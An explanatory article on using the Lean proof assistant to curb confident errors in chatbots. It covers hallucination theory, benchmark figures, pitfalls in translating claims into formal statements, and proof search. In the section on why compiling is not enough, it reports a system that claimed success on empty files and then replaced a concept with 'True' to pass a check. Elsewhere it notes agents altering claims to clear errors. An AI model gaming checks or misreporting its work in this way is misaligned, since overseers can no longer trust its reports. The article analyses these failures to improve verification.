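# Using Formal Proof Checking to Reduce Confident Errors in AI Chatbots

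## Confident errors and what a proof checker can do about them

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. They write fluently whether or not their answers are right. Researchers use the word hallucination for a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. One proposed remedy, taken from mathematics, is to translate a claim into a formal language, in which every symbol has one fixed meaning, search for a proof of it, and pass the proof to a small program that accepts or rejects it by fixed rules. How much this helps depends on the kind of error.

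### Four kinds of error

Definitions of hallucination differ in how much they cover. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) limits the word to "plausible but false statements generated by language models". The 2025 *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* also counts logically inconsistent output. Others distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. For proof checking, it is more useful to ask how the error arose, and a single puzzle is enough to show the possible causes.

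The Star's *Is math the path to chatbots that don’t make stuff up?* describes a 2024 demonstration in which the start-up Harmonic gave its system Aristotle a question about a 10-by-10 table of numbers. If you find the smallest number in each row and the largest number in each column, can the largest of the row minima ever exceed the smallest of the column maxima? The correct answer is no, but a chatbot can go wrong in several ways.

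A chatbot can make a faulty inference, a step whose conclusion does not follow from what came before. For example, it might argue that no row minimum in a table of numbers can exceed a column maximum, because minima are small and maxima are large. The conclusion is true, but the argument does not establish it, since the smallest number in one row can be larger than the largest number in another row.

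A miscalculation is a slip in counting or arithmetic, such as reporting 4 as the minimum of a row that contains a 3. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". Over ten trials it answered 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1.

A false premise is a wrong statement that the argument takes as given. Suppose a user pastes in a table and the chatbot reads an entry of 60 as 6. Even if every later comparison is correct, the final number can still be wrong.

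Finally, the chatbot can invent a fact or a source. It might add that a named mathematician proved the result in a 1931 article that does not exist. When Kalai's team asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, they got three different wrong titles. The consequences can be serious. A court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting research that contained non-existent cases, according to Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The categories overlap, because an invented fact becomes a false premise when the chatbot reasons from it.

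### Why models guess

A language model's first stage of training is pretraining, in which it learns to reproduce the statistical patterns of a large collection of text. Kalai and colleagues show that this stage alone produces errors, even if every sentence in the collection is true. Their proof relates how often the model writes errors to how often it misclassifies statements in a mix of valid statements and an equal number of random errors. A statement is classified as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Apart from small correction terms, the share of errors in what the model writes is at least twice the share of statements it misclassifies. The model will therefore write false statements when nothing in the data distinguishes them from true ones.

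Birthdays are the clearest example. A model cannot work out a person's birthday from a pattern, because nothing about the name indicates the date. For such facts, the authors derive a bound from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If a training set has ten birthday statements, with five for Einstein, three for Marie Curie, and one each for two other people, the singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%.

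The one-off facts matter because they are a guide to the facts that are missing altogether. Alan Turing devised an estimate on this principle: the share of one-offs in a sample approximates the chance that the next draw will be something the sample did not contain. A model that imitates its training text faithfully will state birthdays of unfamiliar people about as often as such text would, and it has no means of getting those dates right. In full, the bound is

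err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the model's error rate and sr is the singleton rate. E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows, which is 364 for a birthday, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to its more likely responses and their actual share of the training distribution. It should be small after pretraining, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would improve the model's training score. The bound holds with probability at least 99%.

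With only ten examples, the correction terms are too large for the bound to be informative, so the list above only shows how to count. With 100 million examples and the same singleton rate of 20%, the 2/E term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points and the term with N about 1.5. The model must then err on at least about 18% of its outputs, minus δ.

This result concerns pretrained models in a simplified setting, and it does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot. As the original paper points out, a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The bound also does not account for every invention. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed successor, notes that books and articles tend to appear many times in training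 text, which should give them a low singleton rate. Models have nonetheless been notorious for inventing references. The later paper suggests that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database.

The miscounted letters have a different cause. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, and "DEEPSEEK" may reach the model as D/EEP/SEE/K, which hides the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and counts reliably. The number of Ds follows from the spelling by definite steps that a machine can check, whereas a date of birth can't be worked out from a name.

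Developers could use training after pretraining to teach a model to abstain when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's standard tests discourage this. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under that scheme, a blind guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365 and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is always the better strategy.

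OpenAI reports that its model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. A later model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the remaining 52%. Ranking the two by accuracy would put o4-mini first, even though it was wrong almost three times as often.

The 2026 paper adds an experiment with a simple safeguard, in which the model is asked twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%. Correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. The paper proposes that each test question state the penalty for a wrong answer. If a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.75 the penalty is three points,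 and an answer with a 75% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as abstaining.

These figures show that accuracy scores favour guessing. It is less certain how much of the guessing in deployed chatbots comes from such scores, because the experiment changed the instructions and the scoring but not the models' training.

### Error rates in 2026

Each benchmark defines hallucination rate differently. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in October 2026, tests models on factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

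Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (the share of non-correct responses that are wrong), at 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, 68%, but its net score (correct minus incorrect answers) is only 46. It therefore gets about 22% of questions wrong, a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it answers roughly 59% of questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly. It gives fewer correct answers than Fable 5.1 but makes far fewer false statements because it abstains more.

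*HalluHard* (2026), a harder test, gives higher figures. It checks for plausible statements that the evidence does not support, using 950 multi-turn conversations on legal, medical, research and coding topics. Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, hallucinated in more than 30% of cases with web search and in 60% without it.

Both benchmarks mainly concern facts and the support for them. Neither counts faulty inferences or miscalculations separately, so their figures don't measure the share of errors that a proof checker could remove.

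### Lean, Mathlib and the kernel

A proof assistant is software that checks proofs mechanically. People or other programs write the statements and proofs in a formal language. Examples include Coq, Isabelle and Mizar, but AI researchers most often use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura, then at Microsoft, released as open-source code in 2013. To mathematicians, formalizing a proof means rewriting it as code that Lean can check.

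Formalizing a proof from scratch would be slow because Lean needs a precise definition of every object in it, even the numbers. Mathlib, a shared library that volunteers began in 2017, supplies these definitions and theorems that its contributors have proved. By May 2025 it contained more than 210,000 theorems and 100,000 definitions. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a two-week workshop in June 2025 at which participants completed a formal proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become less frequent among larger numbers. Future projects can reuse the proof's intermediate results.

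Much of Lean consists of tools that help users write proofs, including commands that fill in routine steps automatically. Users do not have to trust these tools, because a small core program called the kernel checks the finished proof. The proof may come from a mathematician, a search program or a language model, but it must end up as a complete sequence of steps from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems to the statement in question. The kernel accepts it only if Lean's rules permit every step, however fluent the accompanying explanation. The kernel contains no language model, and it returns the same verdict each time it receives the same proof.

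This is why a proof from an unreliable chatbot can be reliable once the kernel has accepted it, setting aside bugs in Lean itself, several of which came to light in 2026. But acceptance shows only that the proof establishes the theorem as stated. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich remarks in the Simons Foundation article that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35 but will not evaluate whether the result is interesting. Lean also does not check whether the theorem answers the user's question.

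### The table question, proved and formalized

In the 10-by-10 table, the largest row minimum, m, cannot exceed the smallest column maximum, M. To prove this, take a row whose minimum is m and a column whose maximum is M. They cross at one entry, x. Since m is the smallest number in its row, m ≤ x. Since M is the largest number in its column, x ≤ M. Therefore m ≤ M.

For example, a smaller table might have the rows 1 3 7, 5 9 6 and 8 2 4. The row minima are 1, 5 and 2, so m is 5, from the middle row. The column maxima are 8, 9 and 7, so M is 7, from the last column. The middle row and the last column cross at 6, which lies between 5 and 7.

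Trying more examples would never settle the question, because there are infinitely many ways to fill a table. The proof covers all of them, and so must the formal statement. In Lean, with Mathlib loaded, it can read:

```
theorem crossing (A : Fin 10 → Fin 10 → ℝ) :
    (⨆ i, ⨅ j, A i j) ≤ (⨅ j, ⨆ i, A i j)
```

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `theorem crossing` | Announces a theorem and gives it a name, here "crossing" |
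| `Fin 10` | The ten whole numbers from 0 to 9, which serve as row and column numbers |
| `ℝ` | The real numbers |
| `A : Fin 10 → Fin 10 → ℝ` | A is a table: given a row number and a column number, it returns a real number |
| `:` after the closing bracket | Separates what is given (any table A) from what the theorem claims |
| `A i j` | The entry in row i and column j |
| `⨅ j, A i j` | The smallest entry in row i, as j runs through the columns |
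| `⨆ i, ⨅ j, A i j` | The largest of the row minima |
| `≤` | Is less than or equal to |
| `⨅ j, ⨆ i, A i j` | The smallest of the column maxima |

⨆ and ⨅ stand for the least upper bound and the greatest lower bound, which for a list of ten numbers are the largest and the smallest. The proof would follow this statement, after the symbol `:=`.

The user asked whether something can "ever" happen, and the answer was "no", so the formal version is a positive claim about every possible table. It has to use ≤ because < would make the claim false for a table filled with a hundred copies of the same number, where the two quantities are equal.

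### From claim to reply

A chatbot with a proof checker first picks out the sentences in its draft answer that a proof could settle. A proof could settle "The largest row minimum never exceeds the smallest column maximum", but not "A mathematician proved this in 1931", which concerns a historical event. This sorting can flag an invented fact or source as outside the proof, but the system needs to search the literature or some other record to show that it is invented.

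Next the system writes the formal statement. Lean requires explicit assumptions, so a faithful translation can expose a false premise, though a faithful translation is far from guaranteed. If the chatbot assumed that no number appears twice in the table, the statement would have to include that condition as a hypothesis. A reader could then compare it with the question, but Lean does not make that comparison. If the chatbot misread a 60 as a 6, the formal statement will contain a 6, and everything after it will be about the wrong table.

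The third step is to search for a proof. A prover, usually a language model trained for the purpose, proposes proofs of the statement. If a miscalculation or faulty inference has led the chatbot to a false conclusion, no proof of it exists in a sound system, and the prover may instead find a counter-proof, a formal proof that the statement is false. For example, a single table of identical numbers refutes the version with <. Failure to find a proof is weaker evidence that the statement is false, since the prover may run out of time on a true statement.

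The kernel checks each step of the proof the prover has found, so faulty inferences and miscalculations in the formal proof cannot pass. Lean also rejects a proof that cites a theorem missing from its libraries, which catches one kind of invented source. Language models make similar mistakes in ordinary programming. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models and found that between 3.63% and 5.02% of the software packages they mentioned were hallucinated. But an error in the chatbot's original prose can survive the check. The argument that minima are small and maxima are large leads to a true conclusion, so the prover can find a different, valid proof while the faulty explanation stays in the draft.

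The last stage is the reply. If the kernel has accepted a proof of the claim, the chatbot can report the claim as proved. If the kernel has accepted a proof of its negation, the chatbot can correct itself. Otherwise it can say that the claim remains unproved, a reason to abstain that does not depend on the model's own confidence. This stage does not test for any of the four kinds of error, and it can introduce new errors because the language model still writes the reply. For example, the model can cite the imaginary 1931 article for a theorem that Lean has just accepted.

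## Translating a claim into formal language

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary prose, mathematical or otherwise, into formal statements. If the translation changes the meaning, a false sentence can become provable, or a true sentence can become refutable.

### How a model writes a formal statement

A translator needs the sentence and enough context to fix its meaning. Nobody can check "so x is greater than 2" on its own, because it depends on what kind of number x is and on what the chatbot established earlier. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, translate a chatbot's reasoning one step at a time. They give the model GPT-4o the question, the context and a few hand-picked examples. When a step rewrites an inequality, the old inequality becomes an assumption and the new one becomes the goal. A step from 2x + 3 > 7 to x > 2 could become:

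```
theorem step (x : ℝ) (h : 2 * x + 3 > 7) : x > 2
```

The bracket that starts with `h` holds the assumption. The theorem covers only the step, so it is true even if the chatbot's assumption that 2x + 3 > 7 is wrong. GPT-4o is also prompted to recognise steps that need no check, such as summaries, and steps that are too hard to express in Lean.

Developers can prompt a general model in this way or train a smaller one to translate. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on university mathematics. The prompt required exactly one theorem, ending in `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and forbade invented definitions and axioms. With one attempt per statement, general models acceptably translated 20% to 27% of the statements, compared with 10% to 14% for specialised translators such as Herald and Kimina-Autoformalizer.

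Lean's compiler then checks the result and rejects a statement that has a bracket missing, uses a name that does not exist in the library, or passes a single number to a function that takes a table. Some systems return the error message to the model, which tries again. Zhang and colleagues built one such system, an agent based on GPT-5.2 that can request a draft from Herald, look up names in Mathlib and run the compiler, for up to 24 steps. In one run, the agent looked up two spellings of a supposed Mathlib term for a constant polynomial, then rewrote the condition in terms of the polynomial's degree.

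### Why compiling is not enough

A file that compiles may contain no theorem. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes an early test in which a system reported that all five of its translations had succeeded, although all five files were empty. It also lists the errors that got past each new safeguard. Once the developers required at least one substantive declaration, the system wrote `def CongruentNumber := True`, which compiles but replaces a concept from number theory with the constant "true".

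Other errors are harder to see. Suppose a chatbot writes, "When x = 2, x − 3 equals x − 5." This is false, since the two sides are −1 and −3. To translate it, the model has to decide what kind of number x is, and it could write either of these lines:

```
theorem over_integers (x : ℤ) (h : x = 2) : x - 3 = x - 5
theorem over_naturals (x : ℕ) (h : x = 2) : x - 3 = x - 5
```

Apart from their names, the two theorems differ in one character. ℤ stands for the integers, which include the negative numbers, and ℕ for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Both lines compile if you add `:= by sorry` to the end. The integer version is false, so no proof of it exists.

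The version over ℕ is provable. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another must give a natural number, so the result is 0 whenever the ordinary answer would be negative. Both 2 − 3 and 2 − 5 therefore equal 0, and the theorem reduces to 0 = 0. Lean's automatic arithmetic command `omega` can prove it, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof. A chatbot that relied on this translation would tell the user that its false sentence had been proved.

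The problem remains when the type is left out, because Lean treats bare numerals, such as the numerals in `2 - 3`, as natural numbers unless the context indicates otherwise. *Hilbert* (2025), a system that builds long proofs from shorter ones, uses prompts that forbid subtraction and division of natural numbers unless the theorem requires them. The prompts also call for explicit types, as in `(2 : ℝ) / 3`.

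Subtraction over ℕ can also be harmless. If n is an odd natural number, n² − 1 never falls below 0, so Lean gives the same answer as ordinary subtraction. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) therefore instructs model judges to identify values that a variable's type allows but the problem does not intend, especially 0 and 1. The judges then check whether the formal statement makes a different claim at those values.

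### Three more traps

Contradictory assumptions make any conclusion provable. Suppose a chatbot claims that the square of a negative whole number is smaller than the number itself. This is false, since (−2)² is 4. But a translator that again chooses ℕ might write:

```
theorem negative_square (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : n ^ 2 < n
```

No natural number is less than 0, so no n satisfies the assumptions. A theorem applies only to cases that meet its assumptions, so this one can have no counterexample. Lean would accept a proof of any other conclusion from the same assumptions, including 1 = 2. Mathematicians call such a theorem vacuous. A system can test for this by having the prover try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone. If the prover succeeds, either the translation is wrong or the user's own conditions conflict.

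Division by zero is undefined in ordinary mathematics, but Lean gives it the value 0. This theorem is therefore provable:

```
theorem five_over_zero (x : ℝ) (h : x = 0) : 5 / x = 0
```

Mathlib similarly assigns 0 to a divergent infinite sum and to the inverse of a matrix that has none. One textbook exercise in the study by Zhang and colleagues asks for a proof that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The exercise takes for granted that every matrix in the set has an inverse, but the agent's translation left this out. Because Lean treats the zero matrix as its own inverse, the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the translation but does not contain the identity.

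Default values can combine with notation errors to make a formal statement false. *Maestro* (2026) describes an exercise in PutnamBench, a benchmark based on an undergraduate competition, that asks for a proof that f(1/2) is irrational. The formal version has `f 1/2`, which Lean parses as f(1) divided by 2. Since f(1) is a divergent sum, Lean gives it the value 0, and the formal statement becomes the false claim that 0 is irrational.

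For convenience, Lean's designers gave expressions such as 5/0 a default value. *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (2025) explains that earlier versions required a proof that the denominator was not zero, which made expressions harder to rewrite. The defaults do not make Lean's proofs unreliable, but they can change what a statement means if the statement itself contains division. Fermat's Last Theorem mentions only addition, powers and inequality, so its meaning doesn't depend on the value Lean gives 5/0, even if a proof of it uses division at many points.

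A translator can also drop or alter a condition. "If a < b and c is positive, then ac < bc" is true, but without the condition on c it becomes:

```
theorem scaled (a b c : ℝ) (h : a < b) : a * c < b * c
```

This is false when c is 0, so a prover could disprove it, and the chatbot would then withdraw a correct claim. An extra condition has the opposite effect. If the translator assumed that c = 1, the theorem would be trivial, and the chatbot could present its general claim as proved when Lean had checked only one case. Loosening an inequality, for example from < to ≤, also leaves a true claim true but weakens it. *FormalRx* (2026), which classifies translation errors, counts this as a mismatch.

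The conclusion can also be too weak when the user has asked for a value. In *Construction-Verification*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give the example of finding the point at which a function is smallest. If the formal statement is only that such a point exists, a model can prove it from general theorems without calculating the point. Yang and colleagues found that models often did this. To prevent it, they make the model define its answer first and then prove that this answer is correct.

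### Testing whether the meaning survived

One test is to translate the formal statement back into prose and compare it with the original. This can reveal a missing condition, but it may fail on the subtraction example. A model could translate `over_naturals` as "when x is 2, x − 3 equals x − 5", which is identical to the original sentence even though the minus sign has a different meaning for natural numbers in Lean.

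Another option is to have a second model compare the prose and the Lean code directly. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each grade translations from 0 to 10, and accepted a translation only if it compiled and both models gave it at least 9. They instructed both models to check conditions, types of object and logical structure, and to reject empty placeholders.

A stricter test uses Lean itself. If a trusted formal version of the sentence exists, a prover can try to show that it and the new version imply each other. Any two provable theorems imply each other trivially, so a method called BEq also checks that each proof uses the statement it starts from. When Zhang and colleagues applied BEq to 183 pairs of accepted translations, it proved 113 pairs equivalent and left 70 undecided.

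*SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) breaks the reference statement into smaller theorems called shadows. If a theorem has two conclusions, for example, each can be a shadow. A translation passes if it implies every shadow and the shadows together imply it. The method agreed with mathematicians on 98.8% of the translations they examined. However, someone has to prepare a correct reference first, which is practical for a benchmark, but a chatbot answering a new question has no reference.

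The remaining test is human reading, which is expensive and fallible. Three reviewers with graduate training gave the matrix translation described above scores of 10, 5 and 2. Published benchmarks contain many errors too. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) ran automatic checkers over five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants. The checkers raised 4,833 findings, and 398 of these were mechanically confirmed, for example by a counterexample or a demonstration that a theorem was vacuous.

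A counter-proof can reveal a bad translation, but it does not locate the error. *Maestro* found counter-proofs for 22 benchmark problems. Most of the errors were in the formal versions, but in one case the source paper was wrong. A chatbot that finds a counter-proof to its own claim likewise cannot tell from the counter-proof alone whether the claim or its translation is wrong.

### How often translations are faithful

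Three studies from 2026 report compile rates separately from faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 227 statements from four university textbooks. Han and colleagues used 178 problems at postgraduate to research level. In *MathAtlas*, Patel, Arias and colleagues collected about 52,000 theorems, definitions, exercises, examples and proofs from 103 graduate textbooks.

| Study and task | System | Compiles | Compiles and passes the meaning test | Meaning test |
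|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, statements | GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | Two model judges |
| Zhang and colleagues, statements | GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | Two model judges |
| Zhang and colleagues, statements | GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | GPT-5.2 alone |
| Zhang and colleagues, statements | Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | GPT-5.2 alone |
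| Han and colleagues, statements with proofs | Claude Opus 4.8 agent with tools | 61.8% | 11.2% | Shadow theorems |
| Patel and colleagues, statements | ReForm 8B | 19.0% | 9.8% | Trained model judge |
| Patel and colleagues, definitions | gpt-oss-120b | 28.5% | 16.7% | Trained model judge |

The tasks and tests differ between rows, so the rows are not a ranking. Han and colleagues also require a complete proof, which lowers the compile rate. Within each row, though, the last two percentages show how far the compile rate overstates success.

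Human reviewers agreed with most of the judges' rejections of the GPT-5.2 agent's translations. Three reviewers, two of whom co-wrote the study, read all 67 translations that compiled but failed the judges, and at least two of the three found 54 unfaithful. The judges were more reliable when they approved a translation. A human reviewer confirmed 67 of 70 approvals, and in a separate sample from Harmonic's system Aristotle, three reviewers confirmed 44 of 46.

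Compiler feedback accounts for much of the agent's success, but also for many of the translations that compile and then fail the judges. Giving GPT-5.2 access to the compiler alone raised the number of compiling translations from 54 to 203 and the number accepted from 45 to 127, while the number that compiled but were rejected rose from 9 to 76. An error message helps a model write valid Lean, but the model can also remove the error by changing the claim. The judges accepted 83% of translations from runs of one or two steps and 12% from runs of 19 to 24 steps. Difficult statements also take more steps, so repeated repairs may not fully explain the drop.

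The figures for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 probably understate how well these models translate. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of their compiling translations, but Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed those rejections and classified only four as translation errors. This review has weaknesses, since Opus was partly assessing its own work and the same procedure had missed about one in six human-confirmed errors. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and Astra and Opus may have seen the textbooks in training.

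This pattern is expected when translators improve and the judge does not. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of all translations are unfaithful, 79% of the rejected ones are unfaithful. If only 1% of all translations are unfaithful, that figure falls to 8%, and the chatbot mostly loses good translations. But a "proved" label depends on the accepted translations, and under the same assumptions the unfaithful share of those falls from about 4.5% to 0.1%.

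Model judges do worse on harder material. The problems collected by Han and colleagues often have several conclusions and need supporting definitions. A panel of three models approved few translations of these problems, and mathematicians agreed with less than a quarter of those approvals. On ProofNet, an undergraduate benchmark with shorter statements, compile rates and faithfulness rates differed by only 2.1 percentage points on average.

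Han and colleagues also recorded whether mistranslations were too weak or too strong. Of 110 compiling outputs from the best system, 20 matched the intended theorem. Another 20 were too weak, meaning they followed from the theorem but did not imply it, and 5 were too strong. For the other 65, Lean could not establish an implication either way. Weak translations are especially dangerous for a chatbot because Lean can prove them even when the full claim is unproved or false.

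### Which fields translate worst

Of the four fields Zhang and colleagues tested, the agent did worst in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. When it had compiler feedback, the judges accepted 59% of its compiling translations in real analysis, compared with 64% in algebra, 65% in topology and 77% in complex analysis, though the last figure is based on only 19 statements. Real analysis may be harder partly because it relies heavily on limits, infinite sums and integrals, for which Lean's conventions often differ from a textbook's.

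Graduate mathematics shows a clearer pattern, with correct translations becoming rarer as the chain of definitions behind an entry grows longer. A definition usually depends on earlier definitions, which depend on others in turn, and Patel and colleagues measured the longest such chain beneath each entry. It averaged about 50 in books on Lie algebras and quantum groups, two advanced branches of algebra, and about 6 in books on set theory and logic. On some 700 entries with the deepest chains, mostly from fields such as algebraic geometry and Lie theory, the best model translated 2.6% correctly. The study used openly available models that are weaker than the current leaders, so its results are more useful for comparing the difficulty of fields than for judging what the best systems can do.

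Long chains of definitions matter because Mathlib may lack some of them. The best models correctly translated 27.9% of the definitions that Mathlib already contained and 16.8% of those it did not. The models have probably seen Mathlib in training, which may explain part of the difference. But the translator also has to write any missing definition before it can state the theorem, and an error in that definition changes the meaning of every statement that uses it. A prompt that forbids new definitions prevents placeholders like `CongruentNumber := True`, but it leaves the translator no direct way to state a claim about a concept that Mathlib lacks.

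More context did not solve the problem, even though some statements need it. One exercise in the collection, for example, asks for two matrices for "the linear homogeneous system in Example 5.1.11", which no one can translate without seeing that example. But when Patel and colleagues added the preceding passage to the prompt, the best model's score on definitions fell from 16.7% to 15.2%.

School-level mathematics can also be hard to formalize. According to Liu and colleagues, Lean handles number theory and algebra well, but geometry and combinatorics can be hard to express in it. This is partly because a sentence about seating guests around a table must be turned into a statement about sets or functions before Lean can check it.

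### When the chatbot misread the question

A translator that works from the chatbot's answer will copy any misreading in it, such as a 6 that should have been a 60. A better design gives the translator the user's original message in a fresh conversation, without the chatbot's reasoning. The translator may then read the number correctly as 60, and the mismatch with the chatbot's answer would reveal the error.

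Comparing two models' translations is less effective when the original wording is ambiguous. Someone who asks how many whole numbers lie between 1 and 10 may or may not want to count the 1 and the 10. Two models trained on similar text may choose the same interpretation and both be wrong about what the user meant.

A system can ask several models to translate a question and use Lean to test whether the translations are equivalent. Disagreement is a warning, but agreement is only limited evidence that a translation is right, because the models may make the same mistake. Suppose two models each misread 10% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would misread only 1%. But if half of each model's errors came from wording that misled the other in the same way, they would agree on a wrong statement for 5% of questions.

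Zhang and colleagues found signs of such overlap among their judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 approved. Many of those approvals were correct, but the researchers caution that the agreement is not independent confirmation, because different language models tend to make related errors. In one case, the textbook assumed only that an infinite series converges, but the translation assumed that it converges absolutely, meaning that it still converges when its negative terms are made positive. Both judges and two of the three human reviewers accepted the translation, and a later check in Lean exposed the error. The study tested how models judge translations, not how often a chatbot repeats its own misreading, so the risk for chatbots is an inference.

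Only the user knows what the question was supposed to mean, so a chatbot could ask them to confirm its interpretation before it starts the proof. Few users can read Lean, so the chatbot would have to state its choices in ordinary language, for example that x is a whole number and cannot be negative. In the subtraction example even this might not be enough, because the user would also need to know that Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 for such numbers. Ordinary software can find such operations in a formal statement without using a language model, and the chatbot could then show the user their consequences.

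Asking users to confirm the translation of every claim would be tiresome. An organisation that translates a policy document can have an expert review the rules once, but a chatbot writes new statements with every answer. The chatbot could ask only when translations disagree or an automatic check finds a suspicious operation. Confirmation would work best for choices that users understand, such as whether to include the endpoints of a range. Few users would notice an unwarranted assumption of absolute convergence, an error that two trained reviewers missed.

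## Searching for a proof or a disproof

A thousand failed attempts by a prover waste only time and money, because Lean rejects them and one accepted proof is enough.

### How a prover builds a proof

Most Lean proofs are sequences of tactics, which are commands such as `omega` that each change the proof state. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes this state as the remaining goals and the assumptions available for proving them. The proof is finished when no goals remain.

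In the simplest method, a language model writes the whole proof at once and Lean checks it. A developer can sample many proofs in parallel, but a single wrong name makes Lean reject a proof, even if the rest is right.

Tree search builds a proof one tactic at a time. The model generates several tactics for the current proof state, and Lean runs them. Each tactic that works leads to a new state, and the model then generates more tactics for that state. With eight tactics per state, a ten-tactic proof is one of 8¹⁰, or about a billion, possible sequences. The search program therefore needs an estimate, often from a trained model, of which states are closest to a finished proof, so that it can explore those first.

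For longer proofs, a prover can split the goal into lemmas, which are smaller theorems that together imply the goal. A plan for the table theorem could look like this:

```
theorem crossing (A : Fin 10 → Fin 10 → ℝ) :
    (⨆ i, ⨅ j, A i j) ≤ (⨅ j, ⨆ i, A i j) := by
  have row : ∀ i j, (⨅ k, A i k) ≤ A i j := by sorry
  have col : ∀ i j, A i j ≤ (⨆ k, A k j) := by sorry
  exact ciSup_le fun i => le_ciInf fun j => (row i j).trans (col i j)
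```

The lemmas `row` and `col` compare an entry with its row's minimum and its column's maximum, as in the earlier proof. The last line combines them, and Lean can check it while both lemmas still contain `sorry`. The prover can therefore confirm that the plan works before proving either lemma, then work on them separately.

Finally, a prover can repair a failed attempt. Suppose it has to show that x² + 1 is positive for every real number x, and it tries this:

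```
theorem square_plus_one (x : ℝ) : x ^ 2 + 1 > 0 := by
  linarith
```

The tactic `linarith` proves inequalities by adding and scaling ones it already has. Here Lean reports that `linarith` failed to find a contradiction, and shows that its only assumption was the opposite of the goal, x² + 1 ≤ 0. The tactic treats x² as an unknown quantity, which could be −5 as far as it can tell. The model reads this message and supplies the missing fact:

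```
theorem square_plus_one (x : ℝ) : x ^ 2 + 1 > 0 := by
  have h : x ^ 2 ≥ 0 := sq_nonneg x
  linarith
```

`sq_nonneg` is Mathlib's theorem that a square is never negative. Since x² ≥ 0 contradicts x² + 1 ≤ 0, `linarith` now succeeds and Lean accepts the proof.

Hard theorems can take hundreds of rounds. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simple repair loop for general language models. The model edits a Lean file, and Lean returns errors and open goals after every edit. When a submitted proof fails or the model reaches a limit on turns, a language model summarises the attempt, and the work continues from the summary and the current file. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 100 competition problems, the loop solved 50 when it summarised after every turn, 72 when it allowed up to ten turns between summaries, and 60 when it allowed up to 200. Frequent summaries discard useful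 detail, but models also seem to perform worse when the record of past attempts grows very long.

### Training on the checker's verdict

Developers can train a prover by reinforcement learning, using Lean to check its proofs, so nobody has to write example proofs or grade the attempts. The prover makes several attempts to prove each formal statement in a large collection. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if Lean rejects it. In one common version, the training program compares each reward with the average for that statement. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempts score 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. The program then adjusts the prover to make proofs like the successful ones more likely.

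The method needs statements of suitable difficulty. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from that statement. A prover with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in eight attempts only 0.8% of the time.

The reward also works only if the theorem statement stays fixed. If the prover could change the statement, training would reward it for replacing hard theorems with easy ones.

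### Counting attempts

Researchers often report a prover's success as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts yields an accepted proof. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

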